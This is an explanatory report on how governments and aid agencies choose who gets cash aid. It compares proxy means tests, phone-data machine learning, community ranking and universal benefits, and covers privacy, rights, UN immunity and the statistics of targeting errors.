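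Suppose a village chief wants a grant for his cousin, who has an iron roof and a motorbike. Under the old system, he adds his cousin's name to a list. If a formula decides who qualifies, he has to persuade an interviewer to record a thatched roof, and a supervisor who visits the house can see that it is iron. The chief can still cheat, but he needs an accomplice and he leaves evidence. The reasoning behind biometric payments is similar. A fingerprint check makes it harder for an official to collect somebody else's grant, and researchers have tested how well this works in experiments.

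The case for data programmes compares them with patronage, which is fair where one leader used to decide in private. The comparison is much less fair to community-based targeting, because residents at an open meeting can object on the spot. The argument also depends on a formula removing discretion rather than moving it. A politician who can no longer choose families may still choose which districts the programme enters, where the cut-off falls, or which villages interviewers visit first.

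Removing discretion also has a drawback. A local official who knew that a charity had paid for Safi's iron roof could have ignored the roof and helped Safi, but the formula that prevents the chief from helping his cousin prevents this too.

### Reaching people in time

After a drought, a family may sell its land, take a child out of school or marry off a daughter, and a grant that arrives the following year will not undo this. The World Bank therefore puts great weight on speed. It admits that proxy means tests do badly in a crisis because they rely on slow-changing facts and old surveys.

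Phone companies keep recording calls when interviewers cannot travel. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of research, describes how Togo's government used phone data and machine learning in Novissi, its emergency cash programme, during the pandemic. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash straight to poor people, was a partner in that work. The World Bank is fairly cautious about such data but agrees that they may be one of the only options after a war or in a sudden crisis.

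Here the alternative to using phone data is a late programme or none, but that comparison is fair only if nothing simpler would be as fast. The Bank itself says the simplest and fastest response is to pay extra to people who already receive a benefit. This needs no new data. But social assistance in low-income countries reaches, on average, only 17 percent of the poorest fifth, so a top-up would miss most of them, along with anyone the crisis had just made poor. The argument for phone data is therefore strongest in the poorest countries, but many of the poorest people there have no phone, a limitation that *Poverty Mapping* reports from research in Afghanistan.

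The argument weakens as an emergency passes and interviewers can travel again. The Bank regards these new data as an interim step until governments can measure income directly.

Emergencies can also lead governments to use data in ways that people would otherwise resist. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2021* (2021) describes how Israel's government began tracking individuals in March 2020 through phone data that it had been allowed to use only for national security. Analysis suggested that the data helped identify more than a third of the country's early coronavirus cases. By late April the Supreme Court had ruled that the government needed a law to continue the tracking. The Gambia also used phone records, but only in aggregate, to map how many people were moving between districts.

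### Being counted

Those maps helped show Gambian officials that the lockdown was hitting poorer districts hardest and that relief should go there. This is an example of the visibility argument, which holds that governments neglect people they know nothing about, so collecting data is a first step towards helping them.

In the World Bank's *Big gaps and big data* (2015), an official recalls talking about the problem of knowing too little at a scientific meeting where other speakers warned about knowing too much about too many people without their consent. The Bank was monitoring poverty in 155 countries but had recent estimates for only half of them, and those were already five years old.

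The *World Development Report* has more encouraging examples. In 2015 Nigeria's government surveyed households, water points, schools and clinics and found that 130 million people, more than two-thirds of the population, lacked adequate sanitation. The president declared a state of emergency in the sector and launched a national plan. In Tanzania analysts could use a household survey to estimate poverty only for 20 large regions. When they added satellite images, they could estimate it for 169 districts with almost no loss of precision.

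Annan (2026), in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, describes a plan to find and vaccinate children who never appeared in a census because conflict had displaced their communities. Jeannie Annan is head of research and innovation at the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid organisation. Her colleagues are using satellite images and artificial intelligence to work out where these children live. They expect to find 10 to 20 percent more of them and to cut the cost per child by a quarter, but the pilots in Somalia had not started when she wrote.

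The comparison with having no data is fair where nobody has counted and where officials are likely to act on what they learn. But almost all of these examples are about places rather than individuals. Nigeria's government did not need to publish or share a list of named people to find out which areas lacked toilets, and Tanzania's poverty map does not identify households. The examples are good arguments for surveys and maps, but they give much less support to fingerprinting refugees or scoring individuals from their phone calls, which need a separate justification. The World Bank also warns that marginalised people may be missing from big data, so a new map could omit them just as the old census did.

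### Whether control has moved

Some defenders accept that data can concentrate power. In his foreword to the *World Development Report*, David Malpass, then the World Bank's president, wrote that accumulating data "can lead to a concentration of economic and political power". The report proposes a "social contract" for data, under which people would receive a fair part of the value and could trust that sharing data would not harm them. But protection was weakest in many of the countries where the Bank hoped data would do most good. The report found that laws in lower-income countries often lacked critical safeguards, and that only a small minority of low- and middle-income countries had adequate rules on cybersecurity.

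The defence of data programmes is stronger on the narrower question of who controls aid. If a chief used to choose the recipients, a poor widow had no control to lose when a formula replaced him. She may have lost someone she could plead with, but someone he would never have chosen may now have a chance of receiving aid.

Auditors can also test a written rule in ways they cannot test a private choice. They can rerun the formula on 10,000 stored questionnaires and count how often it rejects widows, or change one weight and see who no longer qualifies. They can count the widows on a chief's list, but they cannot test how the list would have changed if the chief had judged them differently.

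Critics reply that people can inspect a rule only if someone discloses it. Kenya's government did not disclose the indicators behind its health-insurance formula. Officials can have a reason for secrecy, since an applicant who knows that owning a motorbike lowers her chances may hide it before the interviewer arrives. But secrecy also prevents her from finding out that the formula has treated her unfairly. An internal audit might still find the fault if the ministry ordered one.

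Machine learning makes the problem harder. The *World Development Report* concedes that it produces, "almost by design", a rule that is not transparent, and that discrimination in such a rule can be technically very difficult to find. The Bank's 2022 book describes the added opacity as "a black box on top of a black box". The studies it reviews generally found only small improvements over traditional formulas, and most of the larger gains came from adding better data. Where a one-page regression does nearly as well, it is hard to see why a ministry should choose a model that its own staff cannot explain. Colombia and Costa Rica had nevertheless adopted machine-learning models by 2022.

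Disclosing the formula would answer only part of the criticism. Safi could read every weight and still be unable to reach anyone with the authority to overrule the formula.

### AI after the aid cuts

By 2026 aid leaders were making the efficiency argument under much greater pressure. The National's *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026) reports that official aid from OECD donors, mostly rich countries, fell 6 percent in real terms in 2024, and that the OECD estimated a further fall of 9 to 17 percent in 2025. Annan said aid had shrunk by 25 percent since 2024, while almost 260 million people needed help. She called the need to reach more people with less money the moral case for AI.

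In July the International Rescue Committee (2026) asked technology companies and philanthropists at a UN summit on AI in Geneva to fund such tools. At the time it had nearly a dozen AI projects. By November its *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* put the number at 20.

Few of the projects that agencies described that year are used to choose who receives aid. The IRC has a teaching assistant that works through WhatsApp, and Signpost, a service that answers displaced people's questions. At the same summit, according to Geo News, UNHCR presented a legal assistant for lawyers who represent refugees, and WFP showed an amphibious truck that a driver can steer from a safe distance. These projects may be very useful, but they don't show that an algorithm should decide who gets a cash grant.

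Agencies also set limits on their use of AI. Before any client used Signpost's AI assistant, the IRC tested it for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Moderators and protection officers judged whether its answers were safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52 to 77 percent, and staff reported working about 70 percent faster. Because almost one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a person check every reply and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model.

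An engineer on the WFP truck project similarly said that full autonomy was technically possible, but that no algorithm could safely handle a crowd of desperately hungry people surrounding a truck. Kapila (2026) argued more broadly in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* that AI can make aid more efficient, but that nobody can program it to make moral choices.

Annan agrees with the critics that "people in crisis have the least power to refuse a technology", to contest its errors or to walk away. She proposes testing tools harder before releasing them and publishing the failures. That should prevent some harm, but the agency still decides what to test and when a tool is good enough. Human checking is also expensive, and an agency that adopted AI because it was short of staff will be tempted to check less after the next round of cuts.

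These appeals again rely on a comparison with no service at all. That comparison is fair for an agency that has lost its funding and must quickly decide what to do, but less fair as a defence of the donors, who could have chosen not to cut the funding.

### Warnings from the people who build the models

Joshua Blumenstock is a leading developer of phone-based targeting. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, compared algorithms with surveys and community knowledge in Bangladesh. He also warned his own field in 2018, in *Don’t forget people in the use of big data for development*, that the technology could distract researchers from the hardships particular to each place. He wanted them to work more slowly and pay more attention to the people the data described.

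Five years later, Björkegren and Blumenstock wrote in *Technology for Development* that AI could target aid and credit better but also brought risks of surveillance and misinformation. Most recent advances came from rich countries, where developers had used local data to serve local users, so poorer countries would have to adapt the tools before using them.

Technical methods may reduce some of the surveillance risk. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) adapts differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what anyone can learn about one person from a dataset, usually by adding random noise. In its tests, large gains in privacy often came with little loss of accuracy in choosing recipients. This could make it safer to share phone data with an aid agency, though it would not give recipients a say in whether the agency used the data.

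Aid programmes can expose poor people to those around them as well as to surveillance. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), by researchers who first went to Togo to work on phone-based aid, points out that poor families often share a phone, so a message about a grant can reveal to relatives or neighbours that its owner is poor and about to receive money. Adding noise to a database does not prevent this, and a discreet message does not stop a government or company from misusing the records. The researchers conclude that designers have to deal with both problems.

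## The cases for enforceable rights and for universal benefits

An aid agency can usually decide whether to adopt a privacy tool or publish the results of a failed trial. Some lawyers and scholars want to replace that freedom with legal duties, so that recipients could insist on fair treatment. Others think governments and agencies should mostly stop trying to work out who is poor. They favour universal benefits, such as a pension for everybody over 65, which require much less information about each household.

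### Data justice

Linnet Taylor set out a theory of data justice in 2017. She wanted to connect development scholars who welcomed new data about poor people with surveillance scholars who distrusted such data, two groups that rarely spoke to each other. Her theory has three parts, which she explained in a 2019 interview that she and colleagues published.

One part is visibility, which means that people should appear in data when it benefits them and is a reasonable part of their dealings with the state, but nobody should force them to appear just because a company can make money from it. Safi would want the ministry to know that her household exists, but that does not entitle her phone company to sell a profile of her.

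Engagement with technology means that people should have more equal access to digital services and be free to refuse them. Taylor gives the example of a school or police force that insists on using WhatsApp or Facebook, which obliges people to give data to a company. In an aid programme, this freedom might let Safi collect her grant with a paper card as quickly as her neighbours do with a phone.

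Non-discrimination means that people can recognise biased treatment and challenge it, which is hard to do alone. If a formula overestimates widows' incomes, Safi sees only her own result. Somebody would have to compare thousands of cases to find the pattern. Taylor is wary of telling people to become more "data literate". She thinks the trade in personal data is opaque by design, and that such advice distracts from weak regulation.

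These aims can conflict. A ministry can't easily check whether its formula disadvantages an ethnic minority unless it records ethnicity, but members of the minority may have good reasons not to want it recorded. Taylor offers no rule for settling such cases. She treats the three parts as a hypothesis to develop through fieldwork and public debate. She considers data protection law important but insufficient, partly because governments also use it to help the data market grow, and partly because many countries that have adopted European-style laws can't enforce them well.

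### From principles to duties

Alston (2019), in *Extreme poverty and human rights*, made more specific demands. Philip Alston was then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, an independent expert who reports to its member states, and he was writing about what he called the digital welfare state. Human rights law treats social security as a right, so the state should have to answer to its citizens for providing it. Alston argued that digital systems often reverse this by treating people as applicants who must prove, often online, that they deserve help.

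He was surprised by how many governments had neglected the law altogether. India launched Aadhaar without a legal framework, and the Dutch government did the same with System Risk Indication, a welfare surveillance system. Ministers who skip legislation also skip the parliamentary debate in which the public might have changed the design.

Alston's recommendations and the work of human rights groups point to five duties for ministries and aid agencies:

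1. a legal basis, which authorises the system and limits its purposes before registration begins
2. minimal collection, so that an agency takes only the data it needs to deliver the aid
3. disclosure of the formula, including its weights and cut-off
4. human review, by someone with the authority to set the computer's result aside
5. a remedy, such as back payment, when the result was wrong.

With these duties in force, Safi could have learned how much her iron roof raised her score. She could have shown a reviewer that a charity had paid for it and, if she won, received the missing months of her grant. But a reviewer with the power to restore Safi's grant could also approve one for the chief's cousin as a favour. If reviewers had to give written reasons, an auditor could look for favouritism, though this would take staff time.

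Alston also wanted people to always have a genuine non-digital option, because "digital by choice" tends to become digital only. He wanted governments to legally require technology companies to respect human rights, since voluntary codes of ethics rarely include a way to hold a company to account. Confidentiality clauses and intellectual property rules often prevent outsiders from finding out what a contractor does.

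Consent is missing from the list of duties because it offers aid recipients little protection, and a signed form may protect the agency more than it protects them. In Human Rights Watch's *The Data of the Most Vulnerable People is the Least Protected* (2023), an aid worker in Somalia compares asking hungry people for their data to "dangling a lollipop". Somebody who needs food today can't freely weigh that need against the chance that her fingerprints will cause trouble in ten years. The human rights lawyer Nhando (2026), in *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*, likewise argues that people with no other way to get life-saving help cannot give valid consent.

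Alston drew on about 60 submissions from 34 countries, but many of his examples come from rich countries such as Britain and Australia. He also admitted concentrating on the risks, because the benefits already had many "cheerleaders". His report is good evidence of how digital welfare can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

One of his African examples shows the value and the limits of going to court. In 2019 Kenya's government required everyone over the age of six to register biometrically in order to use public services. After a legal challenge, the High Court ruled in an interim order that registration could continue only if it was voluntary, and that the government could not make benefits depend on it. Nearly two-thirds of the population then registered, while the government reportedly threatened to cut off benefits for those who did not.

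### Why UN agencies are hard to bind

The Kenyan court could at least give its own government an order. National courts have far less power over UN agencies, which have legal immunity under two conventions from 1946 and 1947. Of these agencies, WFP holds records on more than 31 million people and UNHCR has registered over 19 million, according to Nhando.

Suppose an agency wrongly records that a refugee has left her camp, and her rations stop. She can ask the agency to correct the record. If it refuses, the country's data protection authority can't compel it to act, and a court would normally dismiss her claim without considering whether the record was wrong.

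The United Nations' *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law* (2024), a letter from the UN's chief lawyer, Miguel de Serpa Soares, to the EU's data protection board, takes a broad view of this immunity. He wrote that the UN's data are its property wherever they are and whoever holds them, and that only its internal rules can govern them. On this view, a regulator could not inspect refugee records even on a contractor's server in the regulator's own country. He also rejected draft contract clauses from the European Commission that would have let individuals enforce European data rights against UN bodies.

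There are good reasons for immunity. Without it, a hostile host government could use a court order to seize a list of refugees from a group it was persecuting. Removing immunity might therefore give recipients a right to sue but make their records less safe. De Serpa Soares also objected to a few member states regulating an organisation that belongs to all of them.

The UN can still bind itself, and *The GDPR and International Organizations* reports that it approved a set of privacy principles in 2018. (The GDPR is the EU's main data protection law.) Géry and Norodom (2023), in *The Legal Protection of International Organisations' Data*, conclude that the UN's internal rules borrow from European law but are rather vague and don't appear to protect people as well. According to the Geneva Internet Platform (2017), the International Committee of the Red Cross has gone further, with rules that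 let individuals challenge staff decisions about their data and obtain an effective remedy. So an international organisation can offer people a way to complain and obtain a remedy without waiting for a national court.

Outsiders have some ways to press for this. *EU GDPR applicability to international organizations*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that under one possible reading of international law, an organisation could lose its immunity if it offers no redress of its own. Contracts may be more effective, because a supplier can refuse to work with an agency that won't accept a data protection clause. This is the kind of indirect pressure that de Serpa Soares told the EU to stop.

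Donors could make data safeguards a condition of their grants, as Nhando recommends. But staff at aid organisations told Human Rights Watch that UN agencies and donor governments had threatened to withdraw funding if their organisations refused to collect and share data. Human Rights Watch also heard in confidence that aid organisations in some places had succeeded in jointly refusing a host government's demands.

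In May 2026 a cyberattack on WFP exposed the names, identity numbers and locations of 600,000 households in Gaza. WFP told those affected 17 days later. In Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), civil society groups asked WFP for an independent investigation and redress. If de Serpa Soares is right about immunity, no national regulator could have ordered WFP to provide either.

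### Paying everyone in a category

Stephen Kidd, a social policy specialist at Development Pathways, questions whether anyone should score households at all. In an article for the organisation, he explains how he changed his mind about poverty targeting. He now believes its main purpose is to keep costs down and so reduce taxes, particularly on the rich. He wants governments to pay universal benefits that cover the risks of ordinary life, such as childhood, disability and old age. These benefits are also called categorical because everyone in the category qualifies.

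Under such a system, Safi would receive a grant for each of her four children, and her mother would receive a pension. The ministry would need names, dates of birth and somewhere to send the money, but not information about Safi's roof or phone calls. A chief would also find it harder to favour his relatives, because eligibility would depend on age and the whole village knows roughly how old they are.

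The two kinds of benefit differ most when the ministry makes a mistake. To challenge a proxy means test, Safi has to dispute a statistical estimate of what her household consumes, whereas her mother can claim a pension just by showing that she is old enough. Her mother doesn't have to persuade anyone that she is poorer than her neighbours, and a judge could decide her case without evidence from an economist.

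Universalists also reject how most targeting understands poverty. Development Pathways argues that targeting assumes a small and stable group of poor people, whereas by any comprehensive measure about 80 percent of people in low-income and most middle-income countries are poor. That figure depends on a generous definition of poverty. But if most people in a district live on similar amounts, a programme that selects the poorest fifth has to distinguish between families whose lives are much alike.

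Benefits assigned by category also leave gaps. A destitute man of 40 with no children and no recognised disability gets nothing from a child grant or a pension. Someone must also assess disability, which brings back much of the discretion that a simple age rule removes.

### Cost and political support

The usual objection to universal benefits is that poor countries cannot afford them. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, officially estimates the financing gap in low-income countries at 19.8 percent of GDP (Cattaneo, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2024, *Financing gap for universal social protection*). Kidd, Athias and Raj (2025), in *Beyond the unaffordability myth*, estimate it at about 3 percent.

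The figures differ so much largely because they assume different benefits. The ILO estimated the cost of lifting people above the poverty line, while Kidd and colleagues based their benefits on what other countries already pay, as a share of GDP per person. Suppose GDP per person is $700 a year, the poverty line is $500, and one person in 20 is old enough for a pension. Paying each pensioner $500 a year would cost about 3.6 percent of GDP. The median tax-financed pension in Asia and the Pacific is worth 14 percent of GDP per person. At that rate, each pensioner would receive $98 a year, and the total cost would be 0.7 percent of GDP.

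Kidd and colleagues also think the ILO had trouble adjusting poverty lines for inflation where data were poor. The ILO defended its estimate when Kidd and two colleagues published an earlier critique. The two studies also differ in scope, since Cattaneo and colleagues include support for unemployed people and essential health care. Both sides could still be right on the main point. Kidd's benefits are affordable partly because they are small, and his team does not claim they would end poverty.

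Kidd and colleagues accept that most countries could not find even 3 percent of GDP at once. They propose starting with pensions in 2026, at an average cost of 0.2 percent of GDP across low- and middle-income countries, and adding other benefits until the cost reaches 1.8 percent in 2044. A government could first pay only the oldest people and then lower the pension age. It could start child grants with young children and keep paying each child until they turn 18. This plan would still ration a limited budget for many years, but by date of birth instead of estimated poverty. A poor family with a ten-year-old might wait while a richer family with a baby already receives a grant.

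Universalists reply that the size of the budget depends on whether benefits are targeted or universal. Kidd, in *The Political Economy of 'Targeting' of Social Security Schemes*, uses the saying that "programmes for the poor tend to be poor programmes". If most voters will never receive a benefit, they have little reason to defend it against cuts. Kidd, Axelsson Nycander and colleagues (2020), in *The social contract and the role of universal social security*, link universal benefits to trust in government. Universalists expect this trust to make people more willing to pay taxes. In a thought experiment by Development Pathways, the richest citizen does best under a small targeted scheme because it needs so little tax.

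This is plausible, but the evidence is hard to interpret. India's national pension for poor older people pays most of them only $2.30 a month, or 1 percent of GDP per person, which fits the saying. But China's tax-financed pension for rural residents, which isn't reserved for the poor, is worth only 2.2 percent of GDP per person, so wide coverage doesn't guarantee a generous benefit. Countries whose voters already trust the state may also be more likely to choose universal benefits, which would make those benefits look more popular than they could be elsewhere.

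Low- and middle-income countries also run universal schemes, and Kidd (2025), in *Let's not repeat the mistakes of the past 20 years*, counts at least 89 of them. In an older briefing, Pension Watch found that 16 countries were already spending more on means-tested or regional pensions than a basic universal pension would cost. They could have switched within the same budget, though some existing pensioners might have received less.

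### Universal benefits still need identification

A universal pension requires the state to know who is old enough to qualify and whether it has already paid them. Alston reports that 502 million people in sub-Saharan Africa and 357 million in South Asia lacked official identification, and that Liberia registered only 5 percent of births. If Safi's mother has no birth certificate, an official may have to estimate her age from her appearance or ask a village elder, and either might want a bribe.

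Universal benefits take away most of the power to decide who qualifies, but they do much less to limit the power to demand a fingerprint or reuse the data collected. A government may still turn to biometrics to stop people from claiming twice, which causes problems because years of manual labour can make fingerprints unreadable. A charity that feeds everybody in a camp needs no poverty formula, but it may still want to scan everyone's irises.

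### Six disputes

Critics of concentrated control, defenders of data programmes, rights advocates and universalists disagree on six main points, some of them factual and some moral.

The accuracy of targeting is the easiest point to measure. Kidd says that poverty targeting misses most of the poorest people, while the World Bank's economists defend using even an imperfect formula. Better data could show how many families a method misses, but not whether larger grants for some poor families justify leaving out others who are just as poor.

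People also disagree about whether there should be a formula and who should write it. Defenders of a formula tend to trust economists with survey data, while universalists would have a legislature set a qualifying age. In *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, Maritim, Mbau and colleagues interviewed 23 officials and other people involved in a Kenyan scheme that gave poor households subsidised health insurance. People they consulted feared that the government's new formula would miss what communities mean by poverty.

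All four groups care about being able to refuse or appeal, but they want different things from it. Rights advocates want reviewers and remedies, whereas universalists want rules so simple that few people need to appeal. A critic will doubt that either is enough if a refugee who declines an iris scan goes hungry.

Defenders of shared records value their convenience and speed, but the data may later be used for other purposes. Alston considers promises to keep data within one department largely worthless, because a new government or a real or imagined emergency can remove the barriers. How much risk is acceptable depends partly on who might come to power.

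The factual question about technology suppliers is whether an agency could leave one and what leaving would cost. In Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), civil society groups urged WFP to stop using Palantir, after WFP had renewed the company's contract for five years that July. They argued that Palantir's business model makes clients dependent on its engineers. Some of the groups would object to Palantir even if WFP could easily replace it, because of the company's work for the American military and immigration authorities.

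The last dispute is about donors' leverage over governments. Development Pathways' *Taking stock of progress* describes universal schemes that national governments largely designed and paid for themselves, which suggests that a government can build them without a donor's approval. The Bretton Woods Project's *New report debunks World Bank and IMF's claims that universal social protection* (2026) presents Kidd's costings as an answer to the two lenders, whose money and advice carry great weight in poor countries. The dispute involves both the factual question of whether foreign funders change what governments do and the moral question of whether they should, especially when a government neglects its own poor.

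## How accurately algorithms find poor households

Researchers test a targeting method by comparing the households it selects with careful measurements of what households consume. In a national survey in Togo, for example, interviewers spent about three hours with each household and asked about more than 200 kinds of food and other goods. Researchers could then count how many of the poorest households in the sample each method would have selected. Economists have evaluated proxy means tests this way for decades. The evidence on phone-based targeting is newer and comes mostly from programmes in Togo and Bangladesh.

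### From call records to a poverty score

Phone-based targeting starts with a survey. Interviewers ask a sample of phone users about their consumption or possessions, and for permission to link the answers to their phone records. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared samples of different sizes in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. Accuracy rose quickly as samples grew to 1,000 to 2,000 people and more slowly after that, so a fairly small survey is enough to start.

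A program then turns each person's call detail records into features, which are numbers that summarise how the person uses the phone. It might calculate how many different people a woman calls, what share of her calls she makes at night and how many districts she visits. Top-up records also show how much airtime she buys at a time.

Next, researchers train a model on the people they surveyed, because they know both the features and the consumption of this group. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, a study in Bangladesh by Aiken and colleagues, used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. One tree might separate people who top up by less than 20 taka from people who top up by more, then split each group by the number of people they call. No single feature predicts consumption well. The best one in Bangladesh, the average top-up, had a correlation with consumption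 of only 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

Finally, the programme uses the model to predict the consumption of everyone who might qualify, and pays those with the lowest predicted consumption first until the money runs out. Researchers measure the model's accuracy on surveyed people whom they left out of the training, because testing it on the people it was trained on would overstate its accuracy.

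Phone records predict some kinds of need much better than others. In the four-country study by Aiken and colleagues, the correlation between predicted and true values ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 for an index of possessions and from 0.09 to 0.54 for consumption. For food insecurity, it never exceeded 0.17. Phone records therefore seem better at detecting lasting poverty than food shortages, which emergency programmes often need to find.

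### Novissi in Togo

Togo's government launched Novissi in April 2020 without using call records to choose recipients. It had no social registry, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded poverty, but it had a recent voter list that included occupations. People in the capital region with informal jobs could dial a short code on a basic phone, enter their details and receive $20 to $22.50 a month through mobile money. The government paid about 510,000 people this way.

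Later in 2020, Togo's government wanted to reach poor people in the countryside, with GiveDirectly's help. Researchers used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons. They then surveyed 8,915 people by phone and used the answers to train a model that ranked mobile subscribers in those cantons by estimated poverty. The programme had enough money to pay 29 percent of those subscribers.

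*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model using phone data missed 53 percent of the poorest people, while the other methods available to the government at the time would have missed between 59 and 78 percent. But the phone survey was too short to measure consumption, so the researchers used a proxy means test to decide who was poor. That test captured only 48 percent of the variation in consumption, so the 53 percent measures the model's disagreement with another estimate of poverty.

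The researchers also simulated a national programme, using the long household survey to measure consumption directly. Targeting by phone data missed 50 percent of the poorest people, compared with 40 percent for a ten-question scorecard and 37 percent for a newly fitted proxy means test. The government could not have used the scorecard or the means test in 2020, because nobody had collected the answers. It could have paid agricultural workers, whom the voter list already identified, and that would have missed 48 percent, slightly fewer than the phone model. In the 100 poorest cantons, the phone model did better than an occupation rule, presumably because so many people there farm.

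These error rates cover only the final step of the programme. Of every 100 voters in the eligible cantons who were poor enough to qualify, about 40 would have tried to register, and 29 would have got through the phone menus, which took four attempts on average. If the model then picked 47 percent of those 29, about 14 people would have received money. This assumes the steps are independent, which is not quite right, but most of the people who missed out clearly did so before the model ranked anyone.

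Aiken and colleagues also found that the Togo model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they checked only households with phone records. In rural Togo, 33 percent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of men. A woman could register her own SIM card on a borrowed handset, but the model could not score her if she had not used the card in the previous months.

### Four ways of choosing in Bangladesh

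In 2023 Aiken and colleagues compared phone data with both older methods, the proxy means test and ranking by residents, in the same place, apparently for the first time. They listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages of Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh, and measured the consumption of 5,006 of those households. They obtained five months of phone records from all four local operators and calculated 1,578 measures of use for each number. For the proxy means test, they fitted a formula that estimates consumption from 45 facts about each household. For the ranking, groups of 12 to 25 residents in 180 neighbourhoods arranged index cards, one for each household, along a string from poorest to richest.

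GiveDirectly had money for grants of about $300 to 22,000 households, or 21 percent of those on the list. The proxy means test had a recall of 52 percent, meaning it picked just over half of the poorest 21 percent. A ten-question scorecard picked 42 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for five months of phone data. Community ranking picked 26 percent and a simulated lottery 21 percent.

Adding phone records to the proxy means test did not improve it, but the evidence from Afghanistan is more favourable. *Poverty Mapping* scores each method there by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen better-off one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Phone data scored 0.68, close to possessions (0.73) and consumption (0.71), and a combination of phone and survey data scored 0.78. In Bangladesh, phone data scored 0.61 and the proxy means test 0.82.

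Cox's Bazar was a hard test because most of its households live on similar amounts. The same problem appears in the four-country study, where national models of possessions had correlations of 0.44 to 0.60, but models of rural households alone reached only 0.32 to 0.37. A national model gets some of its accuracy from distinguishing cities from villages, which doesn't help an agency that already works only in poor villages.

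In the comparison, the researchers placed the 6 percent of households they could not score at the back of the queue. These households had given no phone number, had refused to link their records, or had given a number that produced no records. In Cox's Bazar the rule did not especially disadvantage the poor, because households without phones consumed slightly more per person than the rest. But in a programme with too little money for everyone, a household that refused to share its phone records would in effect give up its chance of a grant.

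The researchers took more care over who could read the data. Bangladesh's telecoms regulator gave permission, and surveyed households gave consent. The researchers then sent the mobile operators a list of phone numbers and the code for computing the features. The operators ran the code on their own premises, joined the results to encrypted survey answers, removed the identifying details and placed the file on an isolated server at a2i, a government body, where the researchers analysed it. The researchers never saw the raw call records, and the operators could not read the survey answers. After the selection, a2i sent the operators scrambled versions of the chosen phone numbers, which they unscrambled for GiveDirectly.

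This protocol made it hard for anyone to misuse a household's complete record. It also required four companies, a regulator and a government body to keep cooperating, which a proxy means test would not have required.

### What the errors mean in money

Suppose a district has 1,000 households, 210 of them poor, and a programme has $210,000 before screening costs. It can give $1,000 each to 210 households, or $210 to every household. If the methods work as well as they did in Cox's Bazar, the poor households fare as follows.

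| Method | Poor households paid | Average per poor household | Poor households that get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 109 | $520 | 48% |
| Phone data | 67 | $320 | 68% |
| Community ranking | 55 | $260 | 74% |
| Lottery | 44 | $210 | 79% |
| Universal grant | 210 | $210 | 0% |

Poor households receive an average of about $520 under the proxy means test, about two and a half times as much as under the universal grant. But 101 of the 210 poor households receive nothing, while the rest receive $1,000 each.

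Screening costs barely change this result. Published studies report a median cost of $4 per household for a proxy means test, which would take $4,000 of the $210,000 and reduce the average amount poor households receive from $520 to $510. Costs matter much more when the budget is small. If the programme had only $10,000 for the same 1,000 households, the survey would use 40 percent of it, and poor households would receive $14.86 on average. Phone data cost almost nothing for each extra household. With phone data, poor households would receive $15.24 on average, but the programme would miss many more of them.

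Aiken and colleagues made a fuller version of this calculation, which gives more weight to poorer people and some credit for grants to people just above the cut-off. They assumed a $4 survey. Phone data did more good than a proxy means test if the budget for each household screened was below $15 with the accuracy they found in Bangladesh, or below $51 with the accuracy from Togo. Of the cash-assistance budgets in 95 countries, ten were below both thresholds and 19 were between them, so they estimated that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' programmes. The proxy means test was better in the other 66.

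The estimate assumes that a survey serves only one round of payments. A government that uses the same answers for several years, or shares them among many programmes, pays less for each decision, which favours the proxy means test. GiveDirectly's programme in Bangladesh had about $50 for each household screened, and a survey there cost only $1.25. The researchers calculated that a proxy means test would have done more good than the phone ranking GiveDirectly used to choose recipients.

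### Why the poorest look richer than they are

A proxy means test makes large errors partly because of how least-squares regression works. In Bangladesh, the test's formula explained 38% of the variation in consumption (an R² of 0.38). The study cites R² values from 0.32 in Ethiopia to 0.66 in Peru.

Let y be the logarithm of a household's true consumption, p the formula's prediction and e the miss, so that y = p + e. A least-squares fit leaves no correlation between the predictions and the misses. If there were any, the statistician could shrink the squared misses further by changing the weights. The covariance of p with y is therefore just the variance of p. Now plot the predictions against the true values and draw the best straight line through the points. Its slope is:

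slope = cov(p, y) / var(y) = var(p) / var(y) = R²

So, as long as the relationship is roughly a straight line, households with true value y have this prediction on average:

average prediction = mean + R² × (y − mean)

On a log scale, the average prediction is only R² times as far from the mean as a household's true consumption. Suppose a typical household consumes 6,000 a month. With an R² of 0.38, households that consume 3,000 will appear, on average, to consume about 4,600, and those that consume 12,000 will appear to consume about 7,800. Even with Peru's R² of 0.66, the poorer households would appear to consume about 3,800. When a government uses such a formula to set health-insurance premiums, as Kenya's does, this error raises poor people's bills.

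The effect of prediction errors on an aid programme depends on how the programme uses the predictions. If a ministry pays everyone whose predicted consumption is below a fixed line, it will miss many poor households whose predicted consumption is above it. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) cites average exclusion errors of 72 percent and inclusion errors of 37 percent for a basic proxy means test in nine African countries. If the inclusion error is a share of the households selected, the formula picked only about 44 households for every 100 poor households, and 28 of those 44 were poor.

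A ministry that instead pays the lowest-ranked 21 percent avoids this problem, because pulling everybody's score towards the mean does not change their order. It still makes mistakes because individual predictions scatter around the average. Two families with the same roof, rooms and number of children get the same score, even if one of them has a sick father and a large debt.

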